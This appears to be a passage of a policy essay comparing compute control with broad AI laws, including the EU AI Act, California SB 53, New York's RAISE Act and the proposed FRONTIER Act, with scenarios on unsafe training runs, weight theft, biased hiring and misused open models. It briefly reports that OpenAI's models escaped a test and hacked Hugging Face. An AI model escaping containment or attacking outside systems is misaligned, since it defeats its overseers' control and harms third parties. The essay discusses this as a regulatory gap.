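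The company Prime Intellect completed one well-known run of this kind, INTELLECT-1, in 2024 with computers on three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, the training took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Distributed runs have grown since then, but frontier runs have too.

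Other researchers are trying to remove the need for each site to hold a whole model. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, split a small language model into blocks and trained each block separately. Their best version, trained on one machine, had an error of 1.36, against 1.32 for a normally trained model. A run over real internet connections had an error of 1.81. In simulations, results got much worse when fewer than about 60 per cent of the updates arrived in time. Toth and Oprisa work for a company developing the method, and even their own results are a long way from frontier training.

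Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect large training runs to stay in a few big data centres as long as governments allow such runs. A ban would give anyone determined to break it more reason to spread training across many sites, and inspectors might have to monitor fairly small ones. For now, distributed training threatens control less than published weights, which anyone can already use.

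### What better algorithms do for the leaders

Companies with the most compute can use better algorithms too. In the slower version of the example, a small developer with 1,000 chips can match today's 100,000-chip model after 4.2 years. By then, a leader that still has 100,000 chips can train a model with the equivalent of 100 times the compute of today's model. If the leader's compute also keeps doubling every six months, as compute for notable models has, the multiple is more than 30,000.

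Large owners can also run more experiments, so they may well find the next improvement first. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". Raschka's figures fit this account, since open models have come within a few months of the frontier several times without taking a lasting lead. The frontier could therefore stay with a few owners while each older level of ability spreads to thousands of others.

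This lag is fairly reassuring for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but much less so for one that fears a particular ability. A model that can help someone attack a hospital is still dangerous even if a better model exists elsewhere. Defenders can use the better model to find and repair weaknesses first, and AISI describes the lag as preparation time for this purpose. But four to seven months is short for a hospital that takes a year to replace old software.

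Open models also depend on concentrated compute. Akimitsu cites research arguing that the word "open" obscures the concentration further up the supply chain. Moonshot and DeepSeek needed large clusters to train their models, and users depend on these companies for new versions. Alibaba already publishes some models and sells access to others. If the Chinese government told these companies to stop publishing, people could keep using the models already published but might wait much longer for better ones.

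### How governments could lose the option to stop

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed an international ban on training above a set amount of compute. Countries would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and let rival countries check that they were complying. People could keep using existing models that were not dangerous. *The Closing Window* examines what could make such a ban impossible by the time governments wanted one.

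Barnett identifies 15 ways in which this could fail and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. These are some of them:

| Development | Effect on control | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to unknown places | Inspectors cannot find enough of them | With difficulty |
| Distributed training improves | Small sites can take part in large runs | With difficulty |
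| Algorithms improve | Dangerous training fits below the limit | Almost impossible |
| A developer releases a dangerous model | Officials would have to control everyone who can run it | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Restrictions become more costly and unpopular | With difficulty |
| AI companies gain political influence | Governments become less willing to act | Yes |

These developments make one another worse. As algorithms improve, officials have to lower the compute limit and watch smaller clusters, which is a bigger problem if smugglers have already scattered chips around the world. Barnett therefore thinks any lasting ban would also have to restrict some research. Such restrictions would be difficult to enforce because ideas are much harder to contain than machines, as the American government found with RSA encryption.

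Barnett advises governments to preserve the bottlenecks by tracking existing chips, keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and encouraging small buyers to rent from large cloud providers instead of owning hardware. Hilferding expected capitalism to concentrate industry without any help, but Barnett wants governments to keep compute concentrated on purpose. This policy would also make more businesses dependent on the hyperscalers and give more power to whoever controls them.

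Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies and concludes that governments should act early. This is a good argument for steps that impose little burden, such as counting chips, but a weaker one for more burdensome steps, since the same uncertainty could justify almost any restriction at any time. Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to become so, or to help build another model that is. Officials would find it very hard to apply that definition to a real model before its release.

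### Why the plough-maker could not do the same

Hilferding's small producers would always need more coal, steel and transport. The plough-maker uses new steel for every plough, so if the state's steelworks refused to supply him, he would have nothing to sell once his stock ran out. He could not copy steel, and improvements in his craft would not save him much of it. If the steel he needed per plough had fallen as fast as the lower estimate for compute, a plough that took 10 kilograms would have needed about 120 grams four years later.

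A small firm that has downloaded a model needs chips and electricity to run it, but running the model does not use up the chips, which may last for years. The firm can copy the model for another office at almost no cost. The state can refuse to sell it more chips, which would stop it from growing, but its existing business would carry on.

Companies that want to train the next frontier model or serve millions of customers therefore depend on chips and data centres, but anyone satisfied with what the best models could do several months ago depends on them only weakly. A government that firmly controlled chips and data centres would have considerable power over the first group but would need another way to influence the second.

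## Broad AI laws compared with control of a few firms

A law can apply to everyone who runs a downloaded model, even though a government cannot contact each of them individually. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI, and Congress is considering a federal bill. Most of these measures place their main duties on a few companies, so they are closer to direct control than they may appear.

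### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models and for risky uses of AI. The model rules apply to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The developer must document the model, summarise the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright, though open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

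The rules for high-risk uses depend on what a system does, not on how large it is. A program that filters job applications counts as high-risk whether Google or a two-person company made it. Its maker must check the data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. An employer that uses the program must provide that oversight and tell applicants that it uses the program. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. Under the proposal, the duties for hiring systems would start no later than December 2027.

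California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts later fine-tuning towards that total. These developers must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

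New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar. As amended, it has the same compute and revenue thresholds, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares both laws with a third, in Illinois, that also concerns transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

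The federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, has three tiers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out:

- A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new frontier model and report incidents.
- One that has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years must publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly independent audit.
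- One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must let a licensed outside organisation continuously assess whether it is controlling catastrophic risks well enough.

| Measure | Compute threshold | Revenue or spending threshold | Maximum penalty | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 10²⁵ operations for the stricter duties | None | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August |
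| EU rules for high-risk uses | None | None | Generally the same | Original start date August 2026; delay to December 2027 proposed for hiring |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million a year for the main duties | $1 million per violation | In force since January |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million a year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
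| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Two higher tiers, based on revenue and spending | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Introduced in July, not yet law |

California's $1 million penalty, reported by the National Law Review, is tiny for the companies concerned. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company $600 million, and a year-long violation of the FRONTIER Act could cost it $365 million.

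The federal bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July and its referral to two House committees. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no AI bill approved in committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Like the Sanders bill, this one will lapse in early January if Congress has not passed it.

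### General laws for a handful of companies

Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised it for covering only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The highest tier might include fewer firms than the number of banks Hilferding wanted to seize. By contrast, the EU's rules on AI in hiring could apply to many thousands of employers. Targeted control and broad regulation therefore differ partly in degree.

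But a law that covers five companies still differs from a letter to each of them. Each company can read the law's definition before it spends any money, and the law will apply to a sixth company as soon as it qualifies. The law also makes it hard for an official who dislikes one of the five to give it a duty that the others escape.

A poorly chosen definition can also miss an important company. The main duties in California and New York depend on revenue, and the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act require both revenue and spending. Suppose a laboratory raised $5 billion from investors, trained a very powerful model and sold nothing. California would require it to report incidents but not to publish a safety plan, and the FRONTIER Act would put it in the lowest tier. This gap is serious because a model that a company keeps to itself may be at least as dangerous as one it sells.

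### Objections to compute thresholds

Lawmakers use training compute as a threshold mainly because they can measure it. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that compute correlates strongly with ability among models of the same type, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Belfield adds that a developer can estimate the compute before training a model, but often discovers what the model can do only afterwards.

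The correlation between training compute and capability has weakened. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, which improved by spending more computation on each answer. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators get less warning when progress doesn't come from ever-larger training runs. While developers relied on those runs, regulators could see who was buying the chips and roughly predict what the next model would do.

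More recent models support this objection. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's training compute was above the EU's threshold but below the American one, and that Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as well, was trained with less compute than either threshold. If these estimates are right, California would not have required a report on either model.

It is also hard to decide what computation to count toward a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to include failed training runs that a developer had to restart, or the computation used to generate artificial training data. They also ask what would happen if a model kept learning after its release, or if a large model invented a method that made a much smaller one equally capable. Lawmakers could answer each question, but states might answer differently, and companies could arrange their work to stay just below the threshold.

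A fixed threshold also covers too many models over time, as the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's order would have. At the H100 efficiency assumed earlier, that many operations take about 83 million chip-hours, which would cost about $165 million at $2 an hour. As that cost falls, regulators could spend much of their time on ordinary products.

The laws differ in how officials can correct these errors. The European Commission can change its threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator that wants more power. But if more efficient training lets a developer build a dangerous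 model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to pass a new act to cover that developer.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law should apply to large AI developers as companies, whatever models they happen to be training. As an example, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. (Ball is the former official who later criticised the June order against Anthropic.)

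Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicine. A drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it as a product. A bank's safety depends on what it does every day, and one bad decision can make a previously safe product risky. They think AI developers are more like banks because developers keep changing their models, the software around them and the safeguards.

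Regulating the company also covers dangers that do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to vet employees who can sabotage its security, or might let a rival state steal a powerful training method. It might run hundreds of small models that are more dangerous together than any of them is alone. Under a company-based law, the developer might have to report regularly on all its important activities, and nobody would need to decide whether an updated model counts as new.

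A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion, but courts can already treat companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition of AI development is a bigger weakness because it includes work meant to produce reasoning comparable to "typical human cognition", which is even harder to measure than operations. A company could also dispute whether its chips, engineers' salaries or electricity count as AI spending, but auditors know how to examine those accounts.

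A more serious objection is that a company-based law would miss dangerous models behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. If many small groups could build a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, the government might consider restricting who could possess such models. They warn that this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' co-operation. They put more hope in making hospitals, power grids and other essential services harder to attack.

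California's law and the FRONTIER Act already combine the two approaches. They use training compute to decide whether the law applies to a company, then revenue or spending to decide how much the company has to do. This spares small firms, but a company that spent $20 billion on models that each took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train would escape both laws because no single model would reach the compute threshold.

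### An unsafe training run

Suppose a developer starts training a model that could learn to attack computer networks, and has no adequate plan for containing it. A cloud provider could see that the developer was using a large cluster, report it and cut off access. But the provider could not tell an unsafe run from a safe one of the same size, because the difference lies in the data, the tests and the precautions.

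A law can require the developer to assess those risks. Belfield would first require companies to notify the government before a large training run, and later to present evidence that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do. None of the American state laws requires this kind of approval. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

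In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California's SB 53 did not apply, which Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, regards as a mistake. The law's wording helps explain the gap, since losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act would drop that condition.

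*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law before asking the state to strengthen it. The company may have changed its mind about the danger, or it may prefer a rule that also binds its competitors. Either way, the hack gave lawmakers evidence that the law's definition was too narrow, and they can correct it for every developer at once.

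### Theft of model weights

A thief can steal a model's weights by breaking into the data centre, bribing an employee or taking over an engineer's account. A cloud provider can guard the building and may notice an unusually large transfer of data, but it has much less control over the developer's staff and passwords. Belfield cites a 2024 RAND study that ranks security on five levels, and notes that no AI company then met the third level, which should stop criminal gangs. Resisting the most capable states requires the fifth level.

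California requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. But they have to report a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and by then the thief may have had the model for months. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of any unauthorised access.

The Pentagon could also set rules for AI developers through its purchases. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would require AI contractors with deals worth $100 million or more to report stolen weights within 72 hours and say who has access to their weights. These rules might be quicker to introduce than a law for the whole industry, but a developer could avoid them by not selling to the Pentagon.

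Control of chips becomes more useful after a model's weights are stolen, because a rival state would need many chips to serve the model to millions of people or develop it further. Export controls can make that harder, but they would not recover the weights.

### A biased hiring system

Suppose an employer buys a program that reads job applications and gives lower scores to women. The program might need only one chip, or a few pence of rented computing per applicant, so its use of power or hardware would not attract attention. The cloud provider cannot see the applications. Even if it could, it would not know whether the employer had good reasons for its choices.

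Laws on frontier models would not help either, because they address harms such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, which unfair rejections would not cause, however many there were. The government needs rules for both the maker of the program and the employer. The EU's high-risk rules are meant to cover both, and laws against discrimination already apply to employers whether or not they use AI. The example of the plough-maker's apprentices showed the same gap in Hilferding's argument.

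Rules on how AI is used can become very broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans or housing. Because the bill also covered the small choices leading up to a decision, a company might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm selects who sees the advertisement. The EU AI Act also lists targeted job advertisements as a high-risk use, but it exempts some systems that only perform a narrow preparatory task.

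The Texas bill is an example of bad drafting, but it doesn't show that hiring needs no rules. A narrower law could require regular tests of programs that rank or reject applicants and exempt those that help write job advertisements. An order to Nvidia or Amazon could not achieve this.

### Misuse of an open-weight model

Suppose a criminal downloads GLM-5.2, removes its safeguards and uses it to break into hospitals. If the criminal rents chips, the provider can close the account once someone identifies it, but no provider is involved if the criminal owns the chips.

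A law on developers has to apply before a model's weights are published. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a covered developer would have to report on the risks first. The EU can also impose its duties on a foreign developer that offers a model in Europe. But a Chinese developer with no European business has little to fear from a fine, and its model may have taken too little compute to be covered. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies or models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass another law.

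After a model is published, governments have to rely on ordinary criminal law and better defences. Breaking into a hospital's computers is already a crime in most countries, but the police may be unable to find or arrest someone abroad. A rule requiring hospitals to fix known security weaknesses quickly would protect them whichever model the attacker used.

| Problem | What compute suppliers can do | What needs other rules |
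|---|---|---|
| Unsafe training run | Detect it, report it and stop it | Making the developer assess and reduce the danger |
| Stolen weights | Guard the data centre and limit the thief's access to chips | Securing staff and accounts, reporting the theft and punishing the thief |
| Biased hiring system | Almost nothing | Testing the program and holding its maker and the employer responsible |
| Misused open-weight model | Close an identified customer's account | Checking before publication, prosecuting users and protecting likely targets |

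Control of compute helps most with activities that need many chips. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, thinks governments can regulate domestic uses of AI fairly well but would struggle to check what developers around the world are building. Compute suppliers could help with such checks, at least in countries that let inspectors see their data centres.

### Costs, speed and staying power

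Laws on frontier developers are cheap to administer. A company that spends billions on chips can afford an auditor, and officials have only a few reports to read. Rules for every employer cost much more in total, even if each employer spends little. But direct control also causes disruption that does not appear in any budget. The government only had to send a letter to impose the June order against Anthropic, while customers around the world had to stop or rearrange their work.

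Direct orders are much faster than broad laws. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model under it until more than five years later. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order stopping a model on a preliminary finding, but that order would expire after 45 days. A longer order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

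These rules would have made the June order easier to challenge, though the 18-day shutdown would still have fitted within the first 45 days. The bill would also bar federal officials from using any other power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official might get round this by giving a different reason, such as military use by a foreign country, which was one of the grounds for the June letter. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration has regularly prevented releases on "unspecified criteria", so a clear standard would be an improvement even with this loophole.

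Laws can also give the public information that officials would otherwise keep to themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California's law, SB 53, requires developers to publish information that the EU Act has them send to regulators. This allowed the Midas Project, a watchdog group, to compare OpenAI's published promises with its conduct. In February 2026, the group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with one model. Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) reports that in September the group said the company had failed to publish promised risk assessments for its Astra models.

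These are allegations, but they show how little SB 53 requires. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a developer basically has to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires developers' precautions to be adequate. The FRONTIER Act would go further for its top tier by having outside assessors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. That would take a great deal of judgement, and developers would hire their own assessors.

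A law's effectiveness depends on the office that enforces it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters in February that he was building a programme to hold AI companies to account (Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act would create a new Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint, so the department that sent the June letter would also run the regulator. An article in Lawfare discusses another option the executive branch is considering, an industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Such a body would have expertise, but it could also let the leading companies write rules that suit them.

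A general law usually survives a change of government better than an order does. Lutnick could withdraw his letter in a day, whereas repealing an act of Congress takes a majority in both houses and normally the president's signature. The FRONTIER Act would also allow state attorneys general to seek penalties if the federal government did nothing. But it would bar states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers' safety plans, audits and incident reports. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. The act could therefore replace all three, and states would then find it harder to make up for a weak federal regulator.

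### Using compute to enforce a general law

Compute providers can help enforce a duty set by law. Suppose Congress required developers to register every training run above a certain size. A cloud provider would ask for proof of registration before renting out a very large cluster, then record how much computing the customer used. An auditor could compare this record with the developer's own report.

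For example, a developer might report a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations after renting 60,000 H100s for 60 days. At 34 per cent of their peak speed, the chips could have performed just over 10²⁶. The developer might have used the rest for harmless experiments, but the auditor would know to ask about it. Auditors could also send occasional coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, as Belfield suggests. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an unregistered run, and the auditor could detect this without seeing the developer's data.

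If a developer broke the law, its cloud provider could carry out a suspension order. The provider would not have to decide what counted as an unacceptable risk, and the developer could challenge the order in court. The FRONTIER Act's summary lists no duties for cloud providers, so Congress would have to add this one.

Belfield would also make access to advanced chips depend on compliance. Losing the chips for its next model would worry a large developer far more than California's $1 million fine. But officials might use this power to punish a company for something unrelated, such as refusing a military contract. A law could reduce that danger by listing the violations that justify denying access and, except in an emergency, letting a court review the decision before the developer loses its chips.
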